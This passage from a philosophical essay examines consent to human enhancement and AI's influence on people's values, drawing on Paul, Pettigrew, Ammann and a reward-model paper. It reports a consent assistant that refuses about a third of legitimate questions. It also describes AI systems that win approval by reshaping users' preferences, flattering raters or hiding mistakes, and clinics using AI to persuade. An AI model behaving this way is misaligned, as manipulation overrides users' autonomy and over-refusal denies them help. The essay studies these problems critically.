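The privacy experiment gives an idea of how many people a requirement to show understanding can exclude. In the other three groups, Ma and colleagues let parents who failed the six-question quiz about a children's app review the material and try again, but did not let them consent if they failed twice. Only 67 of these 151 parents (44 per cent) passed, so the requirement excluded more than half of them.

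Millum and Bromwich think the standard view requires people to understand too much. They describe a panel of experts that agreed on what people must understand before donating samples to a biobank, a store of tissue and data for research. The experts then learned that a third of potential donors still didn't understand all of it after a review and a second test. On several items, more than 30 per cent of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who got the item wrong. Millum and Bromwich see this as a sign that the experts' intuitions are better than their theory. It could also be a sign that experts lower their standards when they learn how many people those standards would exclude. But donating to a biobank is fairly safe, and it seems harsh to turn away a willing donor for misunderstanding one detail.

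For the same reason, Millum and Bromwich suspect that few participants in real trials gave invalid consent. The figures from Tam and colleagues make me less sure. Participants' ignorance of randomisation does little to weaken Millum and Bromwich's case, since they don't require people to know how a trial works. But about a quarter of participants didn't realise that taking part was voluntary. If they thought they had no choice when they signed, their consent was defective on every account above. Some may have known then that it was voluntary and later forgotten, but that probably doesn't explain every case.

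Poor understanding is partly due to the consent forms. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel and colleagues (2026) gave 334 healthy people one of three forms for the same imaginary study. Those who read the original 21-page form scored 65.7 per cent on average. A 14-page version in much simpler language raised the average to 79.3 per cent, but a three-page version raised it only to 69.3 per cent.

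It seems reasonable to let people consent without fully understanding how a technology works, while still requiring them to understand what they are permitting. How well they should understand the effects depends on what they could lose. A removable implant leaves much more room for mistakes than a permanent change, at least if removing it restores the owner's old memory.

### AI as the one who explains

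AI can answer questions at any hour and in simpler words, so it might raise these scores. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, only a few of them randomised trials. In one of these trials, patients who put their questions about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, to an early version of ChatGPT understood the risks significantly better than patients who had the usual talk with a doctor. In another, some men talked to ChatGPT before seeing a doctor about a vasectomy. The doctors rated these men's understanding at 8.8, against 6.7 for the others, and their consultations were about three minutes shorter. But the ratings were the doctors' impressions, so they don't show how the men would have scored on a test.

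Gan, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, randomised 60 people awaiting knee replacement, of whom 55 completed the study. For half the patients, the surgeon had assistants put their questions to ChatGPT and then explained its answers. These patients were less anxious after consenting (10.48 on a standard scale, against 12.75 in the other group) and more satisfied with what they had learned (4.22 out of 5, against 3.43). Gan and colleagues did not test what patients had understood. The patients also knew which group they were in, which may have affected how they felt.

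Lower anxiety is good for patients, but it isn't always a sign of better consent. Dababneh and colleagues describe a comparison of leaflets about pain drugs in which the AI-written versions had a more positive tone and the traditional ones were more serious. Reassurance can calm patients by misleading them. Millum and Bromwich give the example of a form that says a lumbar puncture causes a brief headache "in rare cases", when up to a third of patients get one.

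Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026), in *RESPECT*, argue that it can be wrong to give even an accurate answer. If a volunteer asks whether she should join a study, an AI that advises or reassures her may push her into joining. They built a consent assistant that declines such questions. It refused 97 per cent of 100 questions designed to trick it, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4 without the extra safeguards. But it answered only 69 per cent of 36 legitimate questions, while GPT-4 answered all of them. They have not yet tested the assistant with real research participants.

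Most of these trials used models that are now several generations old. Newer models probably explain medicine better, but they may also be better at persuading people, and a clinic could ask its AI for the explanation that produces the most sales. Even if every sentence were true, on Millum and Bromwich's account the clinic would still be controlling the decision if it worded the explanation so that patients missed a risk that would have changed their minds.

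### Pressure to enhance

A person can fully understand a change and still agree to it only because she feels she has to. The clearest case is coercion, in which someone controls her decision by credibly threatening harm, which he has no right to do. Consent given under such a threat is invalid. Faden and Beauchamp require only that a decision be substantially free of control by others. Few decisions would meet the standard if any influence disqualified them.

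Suppose an employer tells a clerk to get a memory implant by June or lose her job. Employers may attach some conditions to a job. A hospital, for example, can reasonably expect its surgeons to wear gloves. But brain surgery is a much greater demand, and it wasn't a condition when the clerk took the job. If the employer has no right to demand it, the threat invalidates her consent. The surgeon who puts in the implant might not know about the threat, in which case the blame lies with the employer.

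Now suppose that nobody threatens her. Her colleagues have bought implants that let them remember every client's name, and she is falling behind. She would rather not have the surgery, but she wants to keep up. Schneider fears this kind of pressure, but it is harder to call coercion because no one is controlling her. She has lost an advantage that she had no right to keep. On all three accounts, she can give the surgeon valid consent.

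Pressure to enhance in order to keep a say in politics is more troubling than pressure to enhance for work, because citizens have a stronger claim to a say in their government than to any particular job. A law that took the vote away from people without implants would be coercive, because it would threaten something they are entitled to. They could also lose their say without a law or a threat, if debates became so fast and technical that only enhanced citizens could follow them. A state that could slow its debates down or put them into plain language, and didn't, would share the blame for the pressure.

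One reply is that hard circumstances do not by themselves void consent. A woman with a fatal tumour must choose between an operation and death, yet she can validly consent to the operation. If desperation made consent impossible, doctors could never get permission to treat the people who need them most. I think this reply is right, but it leaves two problems unsolved.

Desperation can impair understanding. *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* describes patients who had received clear information about possibly fatal side effects. One asked, "What's an adverse reaction to getting rid of this?" Some believed their doctors would choose the best treatment for them, although a computer would assign it at random. A clerk who is afraid of losing her home may have similar trouble understanding the risks of an implant.

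The reply also applies only to what the surgeon may do. If a thief takes a man's savings and the man then accepts a dangerous job, he has consented to the job, but the thief still owes him the money. In the same way, a clerk's consent to surgery doesn't excuse a company that helped make life without implants unbearable. If that company also sells the implants, its offer starts to look like a threat.

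Everyone's consent doesn't show that the result is good for them. Imagine ten clerks competing for one promotion. If one gets a brain implant, her chances improve, so the others get one too. The implants may make them better at their jobs, which is worth something, but each clerk has the same one-in-ten chance of promotion as before, and all ten have taken the risk of brain surgery. They all consented, but they might all have preferred a rule that kept implants out of the competition.

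A law could forbid employers to ask about implants or reward workers for having them. This would leave the forty-year-old woman free to buy one for her own reasons, but it would be hard to enforce if implants made people better at their work. A complete ban would be simpler, but it would take the choice away from her, which Sandberg would see as a violation of her rights.

Some people who write about AI risk expect far stronger pressure than this. One forecaster assumes that AI advances fairly smoothly and that superintelligent systems are moderately likely to be somewhat nice, but still expects most biological humans to die, or die out, within about 10 to 80 years. In this forecast, digital minds can copy and modify themselves, and those that grab the most resources spread fastest, so ordinary people lose out unless they change enough to compete. Some people upload (move their minds into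 computers) with consent that is ambiguous at best, and others have to leave their humanity behind much faster than they would like. The forecaster isn't very confident in this prediction, which rests on guesses about how such minds would evolve.

One reason consent to uploading might be ambiguous is that people disagree about whether the person survives. A customer can understand that a company will scan her brain and run a copy, and she can agree to that. But if the company sells the procedure as survival without mentioning this disagreement, it controls her decision by leaving out what may be the most important fact.

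The other reason is pressure, though its effect on consent depends on its cause. If biological life becomes harder through slow competition that nobody directs, an uploader may be like the patient with the tumour, who can still consent even though the options are bad. If AI systems or their owners take the land and energy that people live on, then offer uploading as the way out, they are using a threat. Both are possible under the forecast, and someone living through it might not be able to tell which was happening.

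## Choosing a change that alters what one values

A person can be free of threats and know every risk on the consent form and still have no idea whether a change would be good for her. The man considering a treatment that would make him care more about strangers is in this position, because the treatment would also change how he judged it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't make choices like his the way they usually make big decisions, by imagining how each option would turn out and taking the one that looks best.

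### Paul's argument

Paul (2019) opens *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* by imagining that Dracula offers you one chance to become a vampire. You have toured the castles and met his followers, who are delighted with their lives. A friend who has converted is sure you would love it too, but says only a vampire can understand what is good about being one. So you don't know what you would be accepting, and accepting it would change what you care about.

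An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what a new kind of experience is like, and she could not have learned this any other way. It is *personally transformative* if it changes her core preferences or her idea of who she is. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for those that do both. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is epistemically transformative but rarely personally transformative. Having a first child, Paul's main example, is usually both.

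Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, sets her argument against decision theory, the standard account of rational choice. Under this theory, a rational person gives each possible outcome of an act a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. Suppose a job has an even chance of being worth 10 or 2 to you. Its expected value is 6, so you should prefer it to a job certain to be worth 5.

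A person who decides whether to have a child by asking what parenthood would be like for her has to judge how good or bad that experience would be. Paul compares her to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows all the physical facts about colour, yet she learns something new when she first sees red. Until then she can't say whether red will thrill or frighten her, or how strongly. In Paul's view, a childless person knows just as little about what having her own child would be like, so she can't assign the experience the value her decision requires.

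Rules for deciding under ignorance don't help. A cautious chooser can ignore probabilities and take the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but she still has to know how bad each outcome would be. Paul concludes that nobody can rationally choose either to have a child or to stay childless on the basis of what having a child would be like. She doesn't think either choice is wrong, and she allows that people could decide rationally on other grounds, such as needing an heir.

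Someone who doesn't know what parenthood is like can't assign it a value when deciding whether to have a child. A change of values creates a different difficulty, because even if she knew what parenthood was like, she would value it differently as the person she is now than as the parent she would become.

### Whether anyone can rationally choose a radical enhancement

Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply Paul's idea to enhancement. They argue from three premises:

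1. A choice is rational only if the person making it considers enough relevant information.
2. Transformative experiences, by definition, withhold that information until after the decision.
3. Some enhancements are transformative experiences or lead to them.

If a rational choice is one that serves the chooser's own values and preferences, then in some cases nobody could rationally choose to enhance themselves, even in principle. Such an enhancement could still be good for society.

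Lyreskog and McKeown support the premise about information with the example of a game show. A contestant who wants as much money as possible must choose between a fluffy orange box that makes a vague noise and a shiny purple one that makes a loud noise. Nothing she knows helps her judge which holds more money. If the host then tells her that purple boxes always hold the larger prize, she should take the purple one. They are right that before the hint she has no reason to prefer either box. But taking one would hardly be irrational, since she would go home with nothing if she refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports that Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this kind of choice "picking", and thought that people also pick in some of the largest decisions of their lives. A lack of information may therefore mean only that a person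 can rationally choose either option.

Enhancement differs from the game show because the person already knows her present life, as if one box were open. Lyreskog and McKeown think she can rationally choose to keep that life because she knows it. Paul denies that people can rationally choose to stay childless on the same grounds, and her view seems stronger. If you know that your box contains £100, you still don't know whether to swap it for a sealed one. Familiarity is a better reason for waiting when the change is permanent, since someone who waits can usually still change later. Even then, refusing may not preserve the life she knows. For example, a woman who refuses a memory implant that all her colleagues have may lose her job.

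The premise that people cannot know a transformative experience in advance is true by definition, but only of what the experience is like. People can often choose well without knowing that. Lyreskog and McKeown acknowledge that people can easily watch others swim and decide to join them, even though nobody knows what swimming is like before trying it. They think space travel is different. Many astronauts report that seeing the Earth from space changed them deeply, but Lyreskog and McKeown hold that such reports can never prepare the next astronaut.

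Astronauts' experiences give mixed evidence on whether people can predict how spaceflight will change their values. One set of interviews found common themes among astronauts, such as greater loyalty to the Earth and a stronger wish to protect it, so a trainee can predict some of the change. But Buzz Aldrin came home from the Moon without any sense of purpose and struggled with alcoholism for years. A trainee can't know whether she will react as he did, but that is an ordinary risk, like not knowing whether an operation will succeed.

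The premise about enhancements needs only one example, and the extreme cases provide it. Losing a limb may be transformative, but researchers have interviewed many amputees, whereas no human has had an IQ of 500. Lyreskog and McKeown also discuss a proposal to give people as much empathy for distant strangers as they now have for those close to them. They argue that a psychopath who acquired a conscience would discover a new side of life, and that an equal increase from a normal level of concern would probably be just as much of a shock.

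This is plausible, but it has little bearing on the enhancements likely to come first. A drug that made a man slightly more patient might leave him feeling as he already does on his better days. Someone who got a memory implant after thousands of others could read about their experiences, which the first recipient could not do. Lyreskog and McKeown don't claim that most enhancements are transformative. Their argument is strongest against someone who tries to judge a radically enhanced life by imagining it, and it leaves open whether she could find out in some other way if that life would suit her.

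### What she can learn from other people

Most people have never been tortured, yet they know enough about torture to avoid it. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) use cases like this to separate knowing what an experience is like from knowing how good or bad it is. They imagine a Mystery Closet at a funfair. Thousands of visitors have gone in for some very rare experience, and all of them greatly valued it. A newcomer can sensibly go in too, even though she doesn't know what is inside.

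Even mixed reports can help someone decide. If half of those who try durian like it and half find it slightly nauseating, a cautious person may decline and an adventurous one may try it. People can also watch how others behave, or reason from similar experiences, as when someone who hates anchovies expects to hate Vegemite. Sharadin (2015) likewise argues that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational decision.

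In reply, Paul cites survey research in which no group of parents reported greater emotional well-being than people without children, though she admits the evidence is mixed. She also imagines Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because of the averages. Paul finds it bizarre for Sally to set her own feelings aside. Dougherty and colleagues disagree, because they think someone like Sally has simply learned more about what will satisfy her. They seem right, since people who look up the success rate of an operation are still making their own decision.

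Paul also replies that no one yet has the evidence to say which kind of parent a particular person would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example of this difficulty from the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know that her own chance is one in two. Early users of an enhancement would often be in her position, because a trial with a few hundred volunteers can't include every kind of person. Dougherty and colleagues accept that thin or conflicting evidence makes these choices hard, but point out that it also makes many other choices hard, including ones that involve no new kind of experience.

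Testimony has a more serious weakness when the change alters values. All the vampires recommend being a vampire, but Paul suggests that Dracula's kiss may have twisted their desires. Visitors to the Mystery Closet presumably leave with the same values, so their praise is useful to people with similar values. If the closet also made people love closets, they would praise it even if it was dull inside.

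The man considering the treatment should therefore be wary of asking former patients only whether they are glad they had it. He would learn more from questions whose answers depend less on the patients' new values, such as how often they see their children, whether they have kept their friends and how much money they have given away. He could also talk to their families, who have not had the treatment.

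### Choosing in order to find out

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul proposes that people can still choose transformative experiences rationally by choosing them for the sake of *revelation*, meaning the discovery of what the new life is like and who they will become. A person can know she wants to make this discovery without knowing what she will find.

Lyreskog and McKeown accept that such a choice can be rational, citing people who take psychedelic drugs to go beyond what they can imagine. They add that this motive is largely absent from the literature in favour of enhancement. This claim seems too strong, since Bostrom's story of the tribe in the valley is largely an argument for exploring.

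Curiosity is a better reason for some changes than for others. Someone who had a child mainly to see what parenthood was like would be giving too little thought to the child. Nor can someone use revelation to choose between two unknown lives, because both would be revealing. A patient offered one treatment for greater compassion and another for greater courage would discover something either way. The man in our example wants to help strangers, so it would be odd for him to permanently change his character mainly out of curiosity about the result.

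### Valid consent without this kind of rational choice

Some enhancements may be impossible to choose rationally. Lyreskog and McKeown doubt that this rules out consent or justifies a government ban, because people are free to become parents and to fly to the Moon. They would rather have others help with the decision, much as parents' groups and shared decision-making in dementia care do now.

Legal consent also requires less than Paul's standard of rational choice. Joona Räsänen argued that abortion is a transformative experience and that consent to it may therefore be less stable than people assume. In *Can unpredictability undermine consent?*, Sakr (2025) replies that the law requires doctors to disclose the material risks and reasonable alternatives, and the patient to choose voluntarily. It doesn't require her to foresee how the decision will change her values or her idea of herself.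 If it did, hardly any major medical decision would be lawful. He also points out that continuing a pregnancy is at least as unpredictable, yet nobody demands special consent procedures for giving birth.

Sakr's point fits the ladder of understanding, where no account of consent generally requires knowing what an outcome feels like. Consent determines whether the surgeon wrongs the patient by operating, not whether the patient has good reason to want the operation. A competent adult may authorise something on a hunch.

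The man's treatment is meant to change his values, whereas in Sakr's legal examples, such as organ donation and high-risk surgery, such a change is at most a side effect. The clinic therefore has to tell him about the change, as it would any main effect. It should also warn him that he will probably approve of the result afterwards even if he would hate it now, because knowing this might well make him refuse.

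### Weighing present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, struggled for more than a decade over whether to adopt a child. He knew he would lose time with his friends, which he valued, but he also knew he might come to value time with the child more. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks which set of values should decide such questions. One of his characters, Aneri, must choose between working in conservation and joining the police. Police work would frustrate her now because she likes some freedom to direct herself. But recruits tend to absorb the values around them, and once she had done so, police work would suit her slightly better than conservation does today.

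Pettigrew treats a person as a group of selves who live at different times, with the present self deciding for them all. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he argues that the present self should give some weight to future selves' values because her decision affects them, and may owe some weight to past selves' values if she has benefited from their sacrifices. He doesn't say exactly how much. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), he describes the calculation as a weighted average of the values that the different selves place on an outcome.

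A simplified case with two selves shows how this works. Suppose a woman scores her life at 10 if she stays as she is, and would go on scoring it at 10. Her present self scores the changed life at only 4, but the later self who would live it scores it at 20. Let *w* be the weight on the present self, between 0 and 1, so that the later self gets 1 − *w*. Changing wins when

4*w* + 20(1 − *w*) > 10.

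This simplifies to 20 − 16*w* > 10, so she should change if *w* is below 0.625. With equal weights, the changed life scores 12 and she should go ahead. If her present self has 70 per cent of the weight, the changed life scores 8.8 and she should stay as she is.

The method gives her a way to decide even when she expects her values to change, but it depends on comparing scores across selves. A score of 20 from a later self might reflect a better life or just a more enthusiastic temperament. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Pettigrew tries to put the selves on a common scale, and that it is an open question whether any such method succeeds. Paul also objects that the method treats a person's future self like somebody else, when the point of the decision is that she will become that self.

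Some people would not count the later self's happiness as their own. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who stands to inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He would presumably give no weight to the happiness of the landowner he might become.

### When the treatment produces the approval

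Whoever designs a treatment may also be able to influence how people later score their lives. Suppose a company adjusts the woman's treatment so that her later self scores the changed life at 1,000, while her present self still scores it at 4. The same calculation now favours the change unless she gives her present self more than about 99.4 per cent of the weight.

| Later self's score for the changed life | Changing wins if the present self's weight is below |
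|---|---|
| 20 | 0.625 |
| 100 | 0.9375 |
| 1,000 | about 0.994 |

Capping every self's score at 100 would help a little, but in the middle row she would still have to give her present self nearly 94 per cent of the weight to refuse. A company could use this method to justify almost any change, as long as the treatment also made people love the result. An AI that designed treatments to maximise patients' satisfaction might produce such changes without anyone intending it.

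So later approval can't by itself justify a change designed to produce that approval. In an example from Pettigrew that needs no new technology, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail on a man who is dead set against adopting a child, until he gives in. He comes to love the child so much that, when he learns about the methods, he is happy the government used them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler would allow nudges that make people better off as judged by themselves, and the government's intervention passes that test. But the government still overrode his judgement, even though he was later grateful.

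Being glad afterwards can mislead people even when nobody has manipulated them. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love her child and not want to swap it for any other, but that is a poor reason for not waiting. Regret can mislead as well. Cheragh wants to write a novel, but writing it would raise her literary standards so much that her own book would fall short of them. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. She will be sorry either way, so she can't decide by asking which choice she would regret.

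People's approval of a change is better evidence that it was good if they might have disapproved of a bad one. If a treatment would make 95 per cent of patients glad whether it improved their lives or damaged them, we can't tell from their gladness which it did. Parents' love for their children is similarly poor evidence that having children improved the parents' lives, because parents tend to love their children however the rest of their own lives turn out. Evolution may partly explain that love, but no seller adjusted its strength to get a good review.

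### Aspiration

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks this debate puts too much weight on a single moment of decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her account of *aspiration*, in which a person works towards values she only partly grasps. Someone who wants to appreciate wine, for example, can't yet taste what experts taste. She has what Callard calls a proleptic reason, a provisional reason based on a good she understands only dimly. She can act rationally on it by tasting, listening to people who know more, and noticing what she still misses. Callard thinks parenthood is often like this, because people may spend years thinking and learning about it before they try for a child.

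This answers part of Paul's problem. The aspirant doesn't need to know at the start what the end will be like, because she finds out more as she goes. She also helps shape how she comes to hold her new values. Aspiration doesn't guarantee good values, though, since a recruit to a violent gang can aspire to be ruthless.

Pettigrew's Giang could be an aspirant. He values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. He expects his preferences to move towards hers if he spends more time with her. Giang wants the new values before he has them, unlike Aneri, as Pettigrew describes her, or the man whom the government pushed into adoption. That doesn't fully defend his choice, since his wishes about what to value could change along with his values. Still, he starts the change for a reason of his own, and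 he can stop seeing Gail if he finds her tiresome.

A treatment that changes a patient's values without any work on his part can still leave room for aspiration if he takes it as part of a longer effort. Lyreskog and McKeown mention the philosopher Brian Earp's distinction between psychedelics that cause a moral change in someone unprepared and psychedelics that assist a person who has prepared and taken expert guidance. Suppose the man has volunteered at a shelter for a year and is frustrated at how little he feels for the people he meets. If he takes the treatment to help with what he is already trying to do, he is much closer to Callard's aspirant than someone who takes it because a friend gave him a voucher.

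### Whether small steps solve the problem

Aspiration usually takes time, and many transformations happen slowly. Carel and Kidd (2020) argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that transformative experiences can build up over long periods. Having coffee with a new acquaintance doesn't transform a woman's life, and neither does having dinner with him a week later, but after thirty years of marriage to him she may be a very different person. Ullmann-Margalit recommended making big decisions smaller where possible. For example, a couple who live together before they marry face a less abrupt change and can still back out. One question, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is whether each step could be rational even if a single leap would not be.

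Small steps do help with ignorance. A woman who tries a weak version of an implant for a month learns something about the strong version. Small steps help less when values change along the way, as in the case of the man whose twenty treatments wore away his concern for his old friends.

In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers a pacifist money to take a pill that will make him slightly more murderous. The money would do a lot of good and the effect is tiny, so he takes the pill, and then he gets the same offer again.

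Some invented numbers show what can go wrong. Suppose each payment is worth 10 units to him. Judged by his original values, the first pill does 1 unit of harm, the second 3, the third 5 and so on, because moving a dangerous man closer to killing is worse than moving a gentle one closer. If his values stayed fixed, he would stop after five pills, because the sixth would do 11 units of harm, more than the payment is worth. The five pills would bring him 50 units in payments and do 25 units of harm, a net gain of 25.

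But each pill also makes him care 10 per cent less about the harm. When he reaches the sixth, its 11 units of harm feel like about 6.5 (11 × 0.9⁵), so he accepts it. However many he takes, the harm of the next pill never feels worse than about 7.4. After twenty pills he has received 200, and by his original values he has done 400 units of harm. He would have refused if offered all twenty at once, but each pill seemed worth taking when he took it.

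The pacifist's difficulty resembles temptation, for which Pettigrew reviews several remedies. One is to predict his own later choices. If he foresees that he will take all twenty pills, he should refuse the first, though he then loses the gain of 25 from stopping at five. He could instead bind himself, perhaps by signing a contract that ends the offers after the fifth pill, or resolve to stop at five and keep to it. Each remedy requires him to know at the start that a series of pills is coming and roughly what they do, but the student who asks her AI adviser about train times has no such warning.

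These remedies all let the earlier self overrule the later one. That seems right for the pacifist, but the same rule would stop a committed bachelor from becoming a devoted father. Pettigrew notes that people tend to side with the earlier self against temptation but are much less sure about lasting changes such as parenthood. He also worries that if people had to stick to whatever plan once seemed best, they could never act on a change of mind. And if each self has its own claim to autonomy, binding a future self takes away some of its autonomy.

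So the pacifist needs a limit that can move for good reasons, but not just because the pills have changed him. He could ask a friend who has taken none to decide, after the fifth pill, whether he may continue. The friend can listen to his new arguments and compare him with the man she knew. She might stop the pacifist but let an aspirant like Giang continue. This works only if he gives her the power to stop him before he takes the first pill, and if nobody is paying her to take the pills too.

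## When AI systems shape what people want

The pacifist knows he is taking pills, but a person whose tastes drift over years of using a chatbot or a video feed may never have decided to change, and the company that runs it may not have decided to change her either. So there is no obvious moment to ask for her consent.

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online posts, Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She starts from three premises: human values are malleable, some changes to them are acceptable and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect which changes people undergo. A system that never changed anyone's values could still harm people by preventing legitimate changes.

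### Three ways to love jazz

Ammann judges a change in a person's values by how it came about rather than by the new values, because the change also alters the standard the person would judge them by. Her word "legitimate" comes from political philosophy, where people can call a government legitimate because of how it gained and uses power, even if they dislike its policies.

Her three examples all end with someone who loves jazz. Daniel dozes through part of a concert a friend takes him to, but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts until he appreciates the music as his friend does, which makes him an aspirant in Callard's sense. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system shows Finley many videos about it. A few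 weeks later, Finley is obsessed, reading books about jazz and going to concerts.

Ammann asks how much each of them determined the process, and whether they could course-correct, meaning slow, stop or redirect the change while it was happening. Daniel does well on both counts. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then weakened her ability to leave. Ammann calls Finley's change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley wasn't looking for jazz, the company chose the videos largely for commercial reasons, and feeds like this can encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees and offers her account as a starting point.

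Readers of her posts raised several objections. One thinks people exaggerate how bad it is for values to shift. In this reader's view, when we join a new social group we at first pretend to share its values, and because others notice pretending, we gradually come to hold them. This reader would accept a wide range of values and reject only changes that take people outside it. Someone replied that the limits of the range would be hard to set, and that common sense about values has itself changed greatly over the centuries. The proposal also can't explain what is wrong with Elsa's case, since a love of jazz is well inside any reasonable range.

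The same reader points out that a change isn't always acceptable just because it was voluntary. Taking an antidepressant that changes what you care about seems fine if you choose to take it, but less so if it has a rare effect on your mind that nobody warned you about. This is a fair objection to relying on self-determination alone, and it suggests that a person determines a change only if she knows roughly what it is, much as she can consent to an enhancement only if she knows its main effect.

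Another reader objects to the requirement of course-correction. Suppose you have to cross a hanging bridge on which stopping halfway would be dangerous. You might sensibly agree to a crossing that you can't interrupt. Similarly, a change of values that you can't interrupt might be acceptable if you approve of it now and would still approve if you knew more and had thought longer. Ammann is sympathetic to this argument, but she doubts that there is always a single answer to what a person would want after such reflection, or that we could find it in practice. She accepts that her criterion would rule out some good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless the button somehow made the change legitimate for each person. She would rather miss some good changes than risk the much worse ones that could follow if we gave up the criterion.

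Medicine already allows crossings of this kind, since a patient can't stop an operation halfway through, but she has agreed to it beforehand. Finley agreed only to watch some videos. Course-correction therefore seems most important when people haven't consented to a change in advance, because it may be their only protection.

A third reader denies that our deepest values should change at all. On this view, Daniel keeps his deepest values and only discovers a new way to satisfy them. But the reader admits that real people are confused about which of their values are the deep ones, so Ammann's problem remains. An AI that treated its first guess at someone's deepest values as final would stop that person from finding out that the guess was wrong.

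### How an AI could keep people as they are

Ammann builds her account of blocked change on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*. Values guide attention, so someone who values her health notices food and exercise. Once she expresses that value as a number, such as a daily step count, she starts to miss the aspects of her health that the number leaves out. This makes her less likely to find out that the number was a poor measure of what she wanted.

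AI can strengthen this effect. A manager who reads job applications may realise from an unusual candidate that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing. An AI that ranks applicants by the firm's existing criteria will find good matches faster, but nobody learns whether those criteria are right. Ammann also imagines George, who asks an AI assistant which hobby to take up. If it picks the best match for his current tastes, he is less likely to discover a new taste, just as Daniel would probably never have heard a second concert if he had followed such advice.

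### A model in which the AI can change the person who scores it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI takes an action *a* in state *s*, the world moves to a new state *s′*, and a fixed function gives the step a reward. The AI looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward.

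Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. Their model, a *dynamic reward* Markov decision process, has five parts:

- *S*, the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ, the set of possible cognitive states of the person. Each one, written θ, covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A*, the set of actions open to the AI.
- *T*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that the world and the person move to *s′* and θ′ after action *a*.
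- R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step.

The new element is in *T*. The AI's actions can alter θ, so they can alter the person who scores them. Over a whole run, the AI's score is the sum

U = Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

and designers have to decide whose θ to use at each step.

In their simplest example, an AI can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 in his natural state and at +100 as a conspiracy theorist. Suppose, for simplicity, that he always scores doing nothing at 0, that he begins in his natural state, and that the AI acts three times.

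| Whose preferences score the steps | Always show conspiracies | Always do nothing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Bob at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Show conspiracies |
| Bob at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 | Show conspiracies |

If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that step, his objection counts only once, because after the first step he no longer objects. Showing him conspiracies for *n* steps gives the AI a total reward of 100(*n* − 2), so it loses 100 over one step, breaks even over two and gains 2,800 over thirty. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible sets of preferences and can't change back. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, an AI that maximises current satisfaction will cause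 the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to this way of scoring, since each click records what the user likes at that moment. Chatbot training is often closer to using final preferences, because people rate an answer after reading it. This rewards answers that win the rater over, whether by being right, flattering him or hiding mistakes. Using final preferences is the worst choice for Bob, since it ignores his initial objection and rewards influencing him even in a single step. Pettigrew's weighted average had the same problem when the treatment itself produced the later approval.

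Scoring by initial preferences protects Bob in the table, but only because he began in a state that most of us would want to protect. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and if he recovers, it will try to turn him back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and it is close to what Ammann fears for George. In their more everyday example, a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and it keeps encouraging them although he would have come to question them on his own.

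An AI that follows people's initial preferences can also make them miserable. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The AI motivates him to become one. He then hates the life, scoring it at −10 at every step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have wanted it to.

Stopping an AI from planning far ahead keeps it from working to change people over time, which removes some bad influence but introduces other kinds. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but loses the user's trust later, and only a system that looks ahead will take that loss into account. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

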